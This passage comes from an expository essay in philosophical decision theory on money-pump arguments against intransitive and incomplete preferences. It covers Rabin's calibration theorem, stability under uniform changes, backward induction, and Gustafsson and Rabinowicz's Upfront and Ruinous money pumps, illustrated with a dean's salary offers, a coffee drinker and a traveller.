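| $5,555.56 or more | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| $2,777.78 to $5,555.55 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| $2,277.78 to $2,777.77 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| $2,277.77 or less | C ≻ B ≻ A |

Suppose the dean charges $20 a trade, and each candidate considers each offer on its own and counts what she has paid as a cut in her salary. The Rule 1 candidate would pay just under $400 extra for A over B or for B over C, and up to $100 extra for C over A. These margins never change, so she will keep paying $20 as long as she has the money. The Rule 2 candidate completes 35 rounds and makes two more trades. She has then paid $2,140 and holds contract B, which leaves her $3,360. Trading for the full professorship would cost another $20 and leave her $2,840. She refuses because $3,360 is more than 18% above that.

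Looking for a richer victim worked for the dean in the case of incomplete preferences, but it helps him little here. If each contract pays $440 more at the start, he can collect $2,560 from her. If each pays $450 more, she won't make even the first trade, because after the $20 payment C no longer pays 18% more than A.

The candidate with the stable rule ends up looking less sensible than the other. When she has only $540 left, she still gives up $520 of it for the full professorship, though most of us would expect her to care more about dollars by then.

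Rule 2 is stable under proportional changes, since giving everyone the same percentage raise leaves the ratios unchanged. Rule 1 is not stable under these changes, because if every salary doubles, the gaps become $1,000, $1,000 and $2,000, and the Rule 1 candidate ranks the posts C ≻ B ≻ A. Each candidate is therefore stable under one kind of uniform change and unstable under the other.

### The same small choice at every level of wealth

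Assuming that someone makes the same choice at every level of wealth can have surprising consequences, even when the stakes are tiny. The best-known example is the calibration theorem that Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Suppose a risk-averse person who obeys expected utility theory would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Then she must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, including a billion dollars.

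We can check this by dividing her wealth into blocks of $11. When she refuses the small bet, the next $11 is worth no more to her than the last $10 she has, so the average dollar in the next $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar in the last $10. A risk-averse person values each further dollar no more than the one before, so the average dollar in the last $11 is worth at least as much as the average dollar in the last $10. Each $11 block is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.

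Let the next $11 be worth one unit. All the money she could ever win is then worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

The blocks going down are worth at least 1.1 units, 1.21 units, and so on. Nine blocks make $99 and are together worth at least 14.9 units, so losing $99 would hurt her more than any prize could benefit her.

Rabin's absurd conclusion depends on the person refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. The person with logarithmic utility refuses it only if she has less than $110, since (w − 10)(w + 11) is greater than w² whenever w is greater than 110. Above that she accepts it, so her preference is not stable as her wealth increases. Rabin's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to her, and she will accept large bets on good terms.

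A stable person can't avoid the problem this way, because if she refuses the small bet once, she refuses it at every level of wealth. With exponential utility, she refuses it if r is about 0.0091 or more. Her utility then has an upper bound so low that no prize can make up for an even chance of losing $77. A stable expected-utility agent must therefore either be nearly risk-neutral towards bets of $10 or turn down extremely favorable bets that risk $100.

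Rabin instead uses the theorem to conclude that expected utility theory is an implausible explanation of why people show noticeable risk aversion over modest stakes. A person might refuse small bets at every level of wealth because she judges them by gains and losses relative to her current wealth. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually choose. Giving up expected utility theory does not automatically remove the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories outside expected utility theory.

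### Does rationality require stability?

The best reason to think that preferences are stable under small uniform improvements is that a sum common to every option gives no reason to choose one over another. If the candidate gets an extra $600 whichever contract she signs, the $600 doesn't count in favour of any of them. But it can still change how much the differences between the contracts matter to her.

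The same reasoning would also prove too much, because it would make it irrational to insure a house at any price above the expected loss. Raising every payout by the same percentage favours no contract either, so if rationality requires stability under equal additions, it seems it should also require stability under equal percentage increases. It is hard to see why it would require only one of the two. But an expected-utility agent who always prefers more money can meet both requirements only if her utility is linear, which means that she cares only about the average payout.

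A defender of stability could try to support it with a money pump, as Gustafsson does for the axioms of expected utility theory. This looks hopeless, because the logarithmic agent obeys all the axioms, and Gustafsson argues that agents who obey them avoid exploitation if they use foresight, even when the offers never end. Her preferences shift as she gets richer or poorer, but nobody can use the shift to make her pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise. He introduces robustness under a sweetening with an "if" and doesn't include it in his list of principles.

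Stability is therefore best understood as a description of some agents, much like a constant attitude to risk. If the dean wants a million dollars from a candidate, he has to know both that her preferences are cyclic and whether she follows something like Rule 1 or something like Rule 2. He can't learn which rule she follows from her choices among the original three contracts.

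## Building a pump that takes one payment

If the dean will settle for a single payment, he needs to know only the candidate's cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and an amount she would pay to have A rather than B. He doesn't need to know whether she follows Rule 1 or Rule 2. The original pump needs more than the cycle and this amount, and it fails against anyone who looks ahead.

### From three payments to one

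One round of the original pump requires the chain of preferences that Rabinowicz writes out. If e is the payment at each trade and ≺ means "is less preferred than", the chain is

A ≺ C − e ≺ B − 2e ≺ A − 3e.

With e at $20, we can check each trade to see whether it uses stability.

1. To swap A for C, she must prefer C − $20 to A. This requires only a margin.
2. To swap C for B, she must prefer B − $40 to C − $20. Her margin gives us B − $20 ≻ C, and we then have to take $20 from both sides, which uses stability.
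3. To swap B for A, she must prefer A − $60 to B − $40. Her margin gives us A − $20 ≻ B, and we have to take $40 from both sides, which uses stability again.

One round therefore requires preferences to be stable under charges of up to 2e. This is a weak requirement, because the dean can make e very small. It fails only for someone whose preferences change however small the charge.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove even this requirement by dropping two of the payments, which they call superfluous. The candidate swaps A for C and C for B without paying, and pays only to get A back. She now needs the preferences C ≻ A, B ≻ C and A − e ≻ B. The first two belong to her original cycle, and the third is that she still prefers A to B after paying e, so the pump doesn't rely on stability.

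Putting the payment last avoids an extra assumption. In Dougherty's version, Jones pays at the first swap, so she makes the other two with less money. We then have to assume that paying doesn't change the rest of her cyclic preferences.

A single payment can also bring in more than three equal ones. Suppose contracts A, B and C pay $5,550, $6,050 and $6,550. The Rule 2 candidate still has her cycle, but C pays just over 18% more than A, so she would give up at most $1 to trade A for C. If the dean charges the same price for every trade, he can collect only $3 in the first round. If he makes the first two trades free, he can charge $422 for the last one, because she still prefers A at $5,128 to B at $6,050.

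### Looking ahead

Both versions assume that the candidate treats each offer as if it were her only choice, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who foresees the later offers can refuse to trade, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz accepts that a convincing pump has to work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance, since an exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money even from perfectly rational people.

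A plan alone does not protect her. Gustafsson considers someone who picks the best available plan at each point without asking whether she will stick to it. With cyclic preferences, she needs some rule for choosing among more than two options. Suppose she rules out an option X only if she prefers some other option both to X and to everything she prefers X to. She then rules out A − $20, because she prefers A both to A − $20 and to B, but A, B and C all remain acceptable. She may therefore plan to trade twice and stop at B. Once she has B, however, she can no longer get A without paying, and she prefers A − $20 to B, so she pays the $20.

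She can avoid this by using backward induction. She predicts what she would choose at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start.

- If she held B and the dean offered A for $20, she would accept.
- If she held C and he offered B, she would know that B leads to A − $20. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
- She holds A and he offers C. She knows that she would keep C, and she prefers it to A, so she accepts.

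She ends up with C and has paid nothing. If the dean charges $20 for every trade, she pays $20 for C and stops, which is an ordinary purchase of something she wanted. Rabinowicz shows that the same is true however many options and rounds the pump has. Someone who accepts the first trade already knows what she will end up with, and she accepts only if she prefers that to what she has.

### An exploiter who repeats his offers

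This defence works because a single refusal ends the series. In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that removes this protection, and he published it in 2000. The exploiter repeats any offer the candidate refuses.

Suppose the dean announces that he will make exactly three offers, each to swap her current contract for the next one in the cycle. The result depends only on how many offers she accepts.

| Offers she accepts | What she ends up with |
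|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A − $20 |

She will accept the last offer whatever she holds, because it is always for something she prefers. So at the second offer, she knows one more trade will follow. If she holds C, she will end up with A − $20 by accepting and B by refusing, so she accepts. If she holds A, she will end up with B by accepting and C by refusing, so she also accepts. At the first offer, she expects to make two more trades whatever she does. She will end up with A − $20 by accepting and B by refusing, so she accepts. She makes all three trades and pays $20 for the contract she started with.

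This version needs the same preferences as the standard pump with one payment, so it needs only a margin. If she pays at every trade, it needs the same small range of stability as the standard three-payment pump. In both cases, each of her choices is between two options. Rabinowicz points out that the pump therefore works even on someone who could choose reasonably if she faced all the options at once.

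According to backward induction, she should accept the first offer. But to work this out, she has to predict that she would choose rationally after refusing it. Refusing would itself be irrational, so it is unclear why she should trust that prediction.

Gustafsson shows how this doubt can block the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would stubbornly refuse the others and be left with C. She also expects that if she refused it, she would accept the next two and get B. Since she prefers B to C, she should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would be a mistake, so she expects to be stubborn only after making a mistake. Her expectations are consistent, and the dean gets nothing. To rule them out, we would have to require her to trust her own judgment even right after a mistake.

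Rabinowicz suggests that in a short pump, she could treat past lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replies that it would be quite a coincidence to make two isolated mistakes in a row, and that some people have little confidence in themselves to begin with. (He also accuses Rabinowicz of claiming that the problem does not arise in the pump with repeated offers. The passage he quotes is about the short standard pump, where the claim is correct.)

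### Paying at the first offer

In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a simpler pump, the Upfront Money Pump, that avoids the problem. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean tells her he will make up to three offers. The meeting ends as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay $20 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

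If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. We again start from the end.

- When the dean offers C, she is choosing between C and A. She prefers C, so she would accept.
- When he offers B, refusing would lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept.
- When he asks for $20, refusing would lead to B. She prefers A − $20 to B, so she pays.

She has paid $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept by saying no three times. The argument uses C ≻ A, B ≻ C and A − $20 ≻ B, and we never subtract the same sum from both sides of a comparison. At the original salaries, the dean could ask for $300 and both candidates would pay. The most he could get, in whole dollars, is $399 from the Rule 1 candidate and $338 from the Rule 2 candidate.

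The pump also works on longer cycles. Suppose someone holds X₁ and prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which she prefers to X₁. The exploiter first offers to let her keep X₁ for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers X₂, X₃ and the rest in order until she accepts one. She would accept Xₙ if it were offered, so she would accept Xₙ₋₁ before it, and by the same reasoning she would accept each earlier offer, including X₂. She therefore pays at the start to avoid ending up with X₂. However long the cycle is, only her preference for X₁ over X₂ needs a margin.

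Given what she would do next, paying is a sensible choice. Gustafsson agrees, and says that the argument is aimed at the cycle of preferences, which is what prevents her from relying on herself to refuse everything. (Some philosophers think she could resolve to refuse and stick to it, which is a separate dispute.)

### Why she needs so little trust in herself

In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that is rational by backward induction ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating. They can therefore replace backward induction with a proof that needs much weaker assumptions about the candidate. They assume that she chooses rationally as long as she has made no irrational choice so far, and that she expects to choose rationally at any later point she could reach without an irrational choice. They assume nothing about what she would do after an irrational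 choice.

1. Suppose she could refuse to pay, and then refuse B, without being irrational. She would still be rational when the dean offered C, so she would take it, and she would know this when he offered B. By refusing B, she would be choosing C over B, although she prefers B. Refusing B would therefore be irrational, which contradicts what we supposed.
2. Suppose instead that she could refuse to pay without being irrational. She would still be rational when the dean offered B. By step 1, refusing B would be irrational, so she would accept it. She would know this when he asked for $20, so by refusing to pay she would be choosing B over A − $20, although she prefers A − $20. This is another contradiction.
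3. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational.

Perhaps paying is also irrational, and none of her options is rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that we can consistently suppose that paying is rational. It clearly is if she expects that she would otherwise take B.

This kind of proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. To show that refusing the first offer is a mistake, we would need to know where accepting it would lead. If we suppose that refusing is rational, we learn nothing about how she would behave after accepting, so she may expect to end up with C. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting ends the series, so we don't need to predict what she would do next.

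Rabinowicz came close to this pump in 2001, when he described a BI-terminating series of offers in which someone with cyclic preferences passes up free money. But he still believed that no BI-terminating series could exploit her.

Arif Ahmed has proposed another defence, self-regulation. Roughly, the candidate avoids any choice that could lead to a result she would have rejected if she had seen all the options at once. She would have rejected A − $20, so she refuses to pay and later takes B. Gustafsson replies that the proof above applies to her too, since it shows that refusing is irrational given her preferences. He also gives a pump that self-regulation does not stop, which we can adapt to the dean's office.

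Suppose the candidate holds a ticket that will give her one of the three contracts, each with a one-in-three chance. The dean asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B. At the original salaries, both candidates would accept each swap. Refusing therefore leaves her with the same chances of each contract and $40 less, so she pays the $20. Self-regulation can't help her, because paying and refusing both lead to results she would have rejected in favour of keeping the ticket for free.

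### From cycles to transitivity

None of this affects the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Let A be coffee with three lumps, B coffee with one and C coffee with two, and let ∼ mean indifference. Her preferences are A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. If a café owner tried the Upfront Money Pump on her, she could refuse C at the end and keep A, so she would not need to pay at the start. The pump also fails against someone with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. For a person who can compare all her options, these two patterns and the full cycle are the only ways to violate transitivity.

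One way to extend the argument is to add small charges, or sourings, to turn these patterns into cycles, as in the following example with the coffee drinker.

1. She prefers three lumps to one by some margin, say 10 cents, so A − 10¢ ≻ B.
2. She is indifferent between two lumps and three, so a charge of 10 cents on three should decide the matter: C ≻ A − 10¢.
3. This preference also has a margin, say 5 cents, so C − 5¢ ≻ A − 10¢.
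4. She is indifferent between one lump and two, so a charge of 5 cents on two should decide the matter: B ≻ C − 5¢.

She now has the cycle B ≻ C − 5¢ ≻ A − 10¢ ≻ B, so the café owner can use the Upfront Money Pump. She has a coffee with one lump. He first offers to leave her alone for a cent. If she refuses, he offers two lumps for 5 cents, and if she refuses that, three lumps for 10 cents. She would accept the last offer if she reached it. She prefers two lumps for 5 cents to that outcome, so she would accept the second offer. If her margin in step 4 is at least a cent, she therefore pays the cent at the start to keep her coffee.

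This argument does not use stability, but steps 2 and 4 assume that even the smallest charge breaks a tie, that is, if X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Y⁻, then X ≻ Y⁻. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who rejects transitivity may well reject it too. For example, a traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if Boston cost $1, although she would rather go to Boston for free than pay $1.

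Gustafsson thinks that such a traveller is vulnerable to another pump, which he designed for people who cannot compare their options. Suppose she stays indifferent between the cities at any price difference of up to $2. She holds the trip to Austin, and a travel agent makes her up to four offers, again stopping as soon as she accepts one. She can pay $1 to keep Austin, pay $2 to keep Austin, swap it for Boston for free, or swap it for Boston and pay $1.

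She handles ties with a rule of caution, under which she avoids a course of action if it could turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. If the agent offered Boston for $1, she might accept or refuse. Refusing his earlier offer of Boston for free could therefore leave her with Boston for $1, which is worse, or at best with Austin, which she does not prefer to Boston, so she would accept the free offer. If he offered Austin for $2, she might accept or wait for Boston. Refusing his earlier offer of Austin for $1 could therefore cost her an extra dollar and could not bring her anything she prefers, so she accepts and pays $1 for a trip she already had.

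The rule of caution is the weak point. A traveller who knows she always settles ties in favour of Boston seems to have nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson argues that the rule still applies to her, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. That is true, but it can depend on what she now has good reason to expect she will do.

### Using chance to create a cycle

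Gustafsson's other approach, which he first published in 2010, avoids any assumption about breaking ties. The café owner offers the coffee drinker three gambles, in which the roll of a die decides how many lumps of sugar she gets.

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| G₂ | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
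| G₃ | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

On a roll of 1 or 2, she prefers the result of G₁ to that of G₂, because she can taste the difference between three lumps and one. On any other roll, the two cups differ by a single lump, so she is indifferent. G₁ is therefore sometimes better and never worse, so by a principle of dominance she should prefer it. In the same way, G₂ beats G₃ on a roll of 5 or 6, and G₃ beats G₁ on a roll of 3 or 4. Her preferences now form the cycle G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ≻ G₁, and the café owner can charge her a small sum to keep G₁. The method works on all three kinds of violation.

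The traveller's preferences between Austin and Boston are not a counterexample to dominance, so this argument does not simply assume what she denies. But dominance is close to independence, which Gustafsson later defends using transitivity, and he concedes that the approach with sourings is better in this respect. The coffee drinker might also object that with a fair die, all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup, so she has no reason to prefer any of them. The café owner can meet this objection by using a loaded die.

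Mongin accepts dominance but doubts that we can always apply it. One of his objections is that an exploiter cannot dictate what people believe. If the coffee drinker is sure that the die will never land on 1 or 2, she has no reason to prefer G₁ to G₂, and the cycle disappears. Mongin says that her preferences then form a well-behaved ordering, but this doesn't seem right. They are still intransitive, because she prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁ but is indifferent between G₁ and G₂. In any case, Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which her preferences lead to a loss, and she could easily have believed that the die was fair.

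Mongin's more serious objection is that a person's preferences among the options may depend on the event that decides between them. His example is a climber choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) for next year. All three will be equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he will be indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. If his fitness decides which mountain he gets, he has only one of the three strict preferences among the gambles that a cycle needs.

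The obvious reply is to let a roulette wheel decide instead. Mongin answers that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whatever the wheel showed, so we could not assign him definite preferences for each colour. But Mongin himself suggests that the climber's original preferences could be averages over his possible states of fitness. If the wheel is independent of his fitness, the same averages apply whichever colour comes up, and the cycle returns. Mongin's objection therefore holds only if no chance device is independent of everything that affects the climber's preferences.

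For the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, Gustafsson also has a pump that needs neither dominance across events nor the assumption that every charge breaks a tie. The exploiter offers C with a small bonus before he offers plain C. Gustafsson assumes only that C with the bonus is not worse than A. The person might end up with plain C if she refused the bonus, so by the rule of caution she would take it. If the bonus is small enough, she still prefers B to C with the bonus, so she would accept B when it is offered earlier, and she pays at the start to keep A. This pump does not work on the coffee drinker, because she is indifferent between B and C, and any bonus might make her prefer C with the bonus to B.

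### Pumps that avoid backward induction

Dougherty's Deluxe Money Pump deals with foresight differently. In it, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three swaps, she again has a pint of each flavour, but less money.

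She can see this coming, but it doesn't help her. The table shows what she ends up with, depending on how she responds to the first offer, a strawberry, and to the other two swaps.

| Her other two choices | If she buys the strawberry | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the payment | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts chocolate, refuses vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the payment | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
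| Refuses chocolate, accepts vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the payment | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the payment | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, buying the strawberry gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less of vanilla and a little less money. She prefers that exchange, so she should buy the strawberry whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to the other swaps, so she doesn't need to predict her later choices.

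Dougherty assumes that Jones's ranking of single pints doesn't depend on how much ice cream she has, which amounts to stability under a uniform improvement in ice cream. In the top row, for example, she has a pint of vanilla and a pint of chocolate either way. The assumption is hard to believe of anyone who likes variety, since a person with plenty of vanilla may want strawberry for that reason alone. Because Jones pays at the first swap, her other preferences must also stay the same after that one small charge. The pump cannot work on our candidate, who can't hold three professorships at once.

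Dougherty also has to assume that the agent's choices do not influence one another. If buying the strawberry would cause her to accept the other swaps, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the left side of the top row with the right side of the bottom row. She would then have a pint of each flavour either way, so she would refuse to pay. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her preferences stay the same and that she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice might make her irrational later, and she might then refuse a swap just because she preferred to accept it.

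John Cantwell proposed a pump that requires even less of the victim. The candidate chooses one of three pairs and then takes one contract from it. The pairs are A − $20 or B, B − $20 or C, and C − $20 or A. Whichever pair she picks, she will take the contract with the $20 charge, although she could have had the same contract for free from another pair. But if she started with A and ends up with C − $20, she prefers the outcome to A, and the dean has had to give her a different contract. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore doubt that this counts as exploitation.

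The table compares the main pumps, with e for the size of a single payment.

| Pump | What it needs from her preferences | Stability under uniform changes | What it assumes about her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, three payments | C − e ≻ A, B − 2e ≻ C − e, A − 3e ≻ B − 2e | For charges up to 2e | She does not look ahead |
| Standard, one payment at the end | C ≻ A, B ≻ C, A − e ≻ B | None | She does not look ahead |
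| Repeated offers, three payments | The same as the standard pump with three payments | For charges up to 2e | She trusts her own rationality even after a mistake |
| Repeated offers, one payment at the end | C ≻ A, B ≻ C, A − e ≻ B | None | She trusts her own rationality even after a mistake |
| Upfront | C ≻ A, B ≻ C, A − e ≻ B | None | She trusts her own rationality as long as she has made no mistake |
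| Upfront, with gambles | G₃ ≻ G₁, G₂ ≻ G₃, G₁ − e ≻ G₂ | None | The same as the Upfront pump, and she follows dominance across events |
| Cantwell's three pairs | A − e ≻ B, B − e ≻ C, C − e ≻ A | None | She takes the option she prefers from the pair she picks |
| Deluxe | A cycle among single pints, with a margin where she pays | For the other pints she holds, and for one charge of e | Her choices do not influence one another |

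## Extending the pump to any sum

The Upfront Money Pump ends after one payment, so the dean can collect no more than the candidate would give up to have A rather than B, which is $399 for the Rule 1 candidate. But the dean can make that single payment much larger by adding later offers to the sequence.

### A hundred million offers

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz give a version that takes a million dollars. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean hands her a list of everything he will offer. As before, he makes the offers in order, and the meeting ends when she accepts one.

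| Offer | What she has if she accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1st | A − $1,000,000.02 |
| 2nd | B − $1,000,000.01 |
| 3rd | C − $1,000,000.00 |
| 4th | A − $999,999.99 |
| … | … |
| 100,000,000th | A − $0.03 |
| 100,000,001st | B − $0.02 |
| 100,000,002nd | C − $0.01 |
| She refuses them all | A |

There are 100,000,002 offers. The first costs 100,000,002 cents, and each one after it costs one cent less, so the last costs one cent. The first price is two cents over a million dollars because A comes up only at multiples of three cents. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump.

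For the pump to work, the candidate must prefer every offer to the one after it, and the last offer to A. She does if she has a fixed margin of one cent.

If she reached the last offer, she would pay a cent for C rather than keep A. Refusing the offer before it would therefore get her C for one cent, but she prefers B for two cents. A hundred million offers are too many to check this way, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz suggest a proof by induction on the length of the series. To fill in that proof, we need to show that if n offers are left and she has made no irrational choice so far, it is irrational for her to refuse the next one.

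1. If one offer is left, she is choosing between C − $0.01 and A. She prefers C − $0.01, so refusing is irrational.
2. Suppose the claim is true for n offers, and she has n + 1 left. If she could refuse the next one without being irrational, she would still be rational at the offer after it, and by the claim for n she would accept that one. She knows this. By refusing, she would be choosing the later offer over the present one, although she prefers the present one. Refusing is therefore irrational.
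3. The claim is true for one offer, and whenever it is true for some number of offers, it is true for one more. It is therefore true for 100,000,002.

The proof asks her to trust her own rationality no more than the three-offer version does.

She pays at the first offer, so the dean never makes the others. At one offer a second, the whole list would take him more than three years. Rabinowicz proves that lengthening the pump with repeated offers works for any number of rounds, but this is more laborious because the victim would have to hand over a cent a hundred million times.

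If we asked the candidate whether she would rather have A or A minus a million dollars, she would of course choose A. Her payment depends on a chain of comparisons in which the prices never differ by more than a cent:

A − $1,000,000.02 ≻ B − $1,000,000.01 ≻ … ≻ C − $0.01 ≻ A.

If her preferences were transitive, the chain would imply that she prefers paying a million dollars for A to having it for free.

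Larger steps make the list shorter. If each price is $20 above the next, 50,001 offers are enough for a million dollars. The dean can also use a different step for each pair of contracts. The Rule 1 candidate will pay $100 extra for C over A, $399 extra for B over C, and $399 extra for A over B, so the price of A can rise by $898 every three offers. With 15 offers, he can take $4,490 of her $5,000 salary at once.

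### A victim with enough money

A candidate on $5,000 a year cannot pay a million dollars, and nobody can pay without limit. It is also unclear what it would mean for her to prefer A − $1,000,000.02 to B − $1,000,000.01 if she could never be in either position. As with incomplete preferences, the dean can avoid both problems by choosing a richer victim.

Suppose an exploiter wants to take a sum S in steps of d, where d is small enough that the candidate prefers A − d to B, B − d to C, and C − d to A. Let S be a multiple of 3d. If the candidate's preferences are stable under improvements, the exploiter can take S from someone who has the same preferences and starts with A + S.

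1. Take any of the three preferences and write it as X − d ≻ Y.
2. Let c be any price on the list below S, starting with zero. Since S − c is greater than zero, adding it to both sides is a uniform improvement. By stability, X + S − c − d ≻ Y + S − c.
3. This says that someone who starts with an extra S prefers X at a price of c + d to Y at a price of c. As c runs through 0, d, 2d and so on up to S − d, we get every comparison the pump needs.

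The first offer on the list is A + S − S, which is A. She accepts it and loses the whole sum. The derivation only adds money to both sides, so it doesn't require anyone's preferences to stay the same if they become poor.

A candidate's preferences can cover situations she will never be in, so what would happen to a millionaire is relevant even if she has only $5,000. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. He compares this to a calculator, which can work out any sum without storing every answer. The candidate may therefore already have a preference between A and C with a million dollars added to each, even if nobody ever asks her about it.

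The argument needs only one possible situation because of what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. He defends the principle on the grounds that there is no rational luck, meaning that a person does not become rational just because no exploiter has found her. He gives the same answer to Richard Pettigrew's objection that someone may think she is unlikely ever to face such a scheme.

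The situation must be possible. Gustafsson calls this a substantial assumption because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order a pump requires. A larger bank balance doesn't raise this problem.

### Prices that rise unevenly

The Rule 2 candidate, who takes the higher rank unless the other post pays at least 18% more, does not have stable preferences. At the original salaries, the one-cent list works on her only up to a price of $2,222.16. If the list starts at that price, she pays it to keep A. If the dean announces the full list of a hundred million offers, she refuses each one until he offers B for $2,222.18. He gains two cents and has to give up another contract.

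A richer victim is no help to him while the differences in pay stay the same, but he can change them. Suppose each contract pays a million dollars more, so that she holds A at $1,005,000, and he makes these offers:

| Offer | Contract | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | $851,696 |
| 2nd | B | $1,005,001 |
| 3rd | C | $1,185,900 |
| She refuses them all | A | $1,005,000 |

The third offer pays exactly 18% more than the contract she holds, so she would accept it. The third offer pays just under 18% more than the second, so she would accept the second rather than wait. The second pays just under 18% more than the first, so she accepts the first and gives up $153,304 to keep her rank. The dean never has to pay the large raise he promised her for becoming an assistant professor.

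He can add three more offers before these, scaled to the lower salary, and take about 15% of what she would have left. Over 33 rounds, or 99 offers, he takes more than a million dollars.

This works because her preferences are stable under proportional changes. Stability under uniform improvements guarantees that the dean can take any sum, but he may be able to do so even if her preferences lack that stability.

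### People who cannot compare their options

Gustafsson briefly describes a similar extension for people with incomplete preferences. He puts many copies of his four-offer pump one after another, with the largest payments first. For example, the traveller holds a trip to Austin and has no preference between Austin and Boston at any price difference of up to $2. The travel agent now has eight offers and will stop as soon as the traveller accepts one.

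| Offer | What she has if she accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1st | Austin − $2 |
| 2nd | Austin − $3 |
| 3rd | Boston − $1 |
| 4th | Boston − $2 |
| 5th | Austin − $1 |
| 6th | Austin − $2 |
| 7th | Boston |
| 8th | Boston − $1 |
| She refuses them all | Austin |

The last four offers are the original pump. If she got that far, the rule of caution would lead her to accept the fifth offer and pay $1 for Austin. At the fourth offer, she would therefore be choosing between Boston − $2 and Austin − $1. She has no preference between these, so she might choose either.

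This makes it risky to refuse the third offer, Boston − $1, because she might end up paying $2 for Boston and could not end up with anything she prefers to that offer. By the rule of caution, she accepts it. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between Austin − $3 and Boston − $1, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost her an extra dollar and could not get her anything she prefers to it, so she pays $2 to keep Austin. Each further set of four offers adds a dollar to her loss, and she would lose a million dollars over four million offers.

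Gustafsson assumes here that her preferences are robust for small differences in money. The pump requires that she still have no preference between the cities when both trips become more expensive. Stability under improvements is enough to ensure this. Suppose she has no preference between two trips but would have one if both cost $1,000 more. Giving her back the $1,000 would be a uniform improvement, so she would keep that preference. She would then have a preference between the original trips, which contradicts the supposition that she has none.

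The dean can therefore use stability under improvements to find a cycle at higher levels of wealth, while the travel agent can use it to show that his customer still cannot compare the cities when she is poorer. He can't use it to show that she would be unable to compare them if she were richer, because extra money might give her a preference she lacks now. If she has $3,000, he can take up to $3,000, but to take any sum he likes, he has to find someone who cannot compare the cities however rich she is.

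(The long pump depends on the rule of caution at every stage, so any doubt about that rule applies here too.)

### When shrinking payments add up

The published versions assume a payment of fixed size, but a candidate whose payments shrink may also lose any sum. To find when this happens, let m(c) be the most she would pay for the next contract in the cycle after she has paid a total of c.

Suppose that for every sum S, there is a δ greater than zero such that m(c) is at least δ whenever c is no more than S. If the dean always charges the most she will pay, each payment is at least δ until the total reaches S, so she loses S after at most S/δ payments, rounded up to a whole number. A fixed margin would require the same δ for every S, but here δ can shrink as S grows. If m is continuous and never falls to zero, such a δ always exists, because a continuous function has a smallest value on the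 range from 0 to S, inclusive.

The candidate who pays $20, then $10, then $5, and so on does not meet this condition. After she has paid c, her next payment is half of $40 − c, so m falls to zero at $40. More generally, if she always pays half of what remains of some amount W, her total after n payments is

W(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which is always less than W. That can still be nearly everything she has. If W is her salary of $5,000, she has $4.88 left after ten payments. And if W is whatever she starts with, the dean can take any sum by choosing a richer victim. He can't do this if W is $40 for everyone.

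A margin that falls to zero at W does not always keep her loss below W. Suppose each payment, in dollars, is the square root of what remains of $40. After ten payments, 67 cents remain. The square root of 0.67 is about 0.82, so her eleventh payment takes the total past $40.

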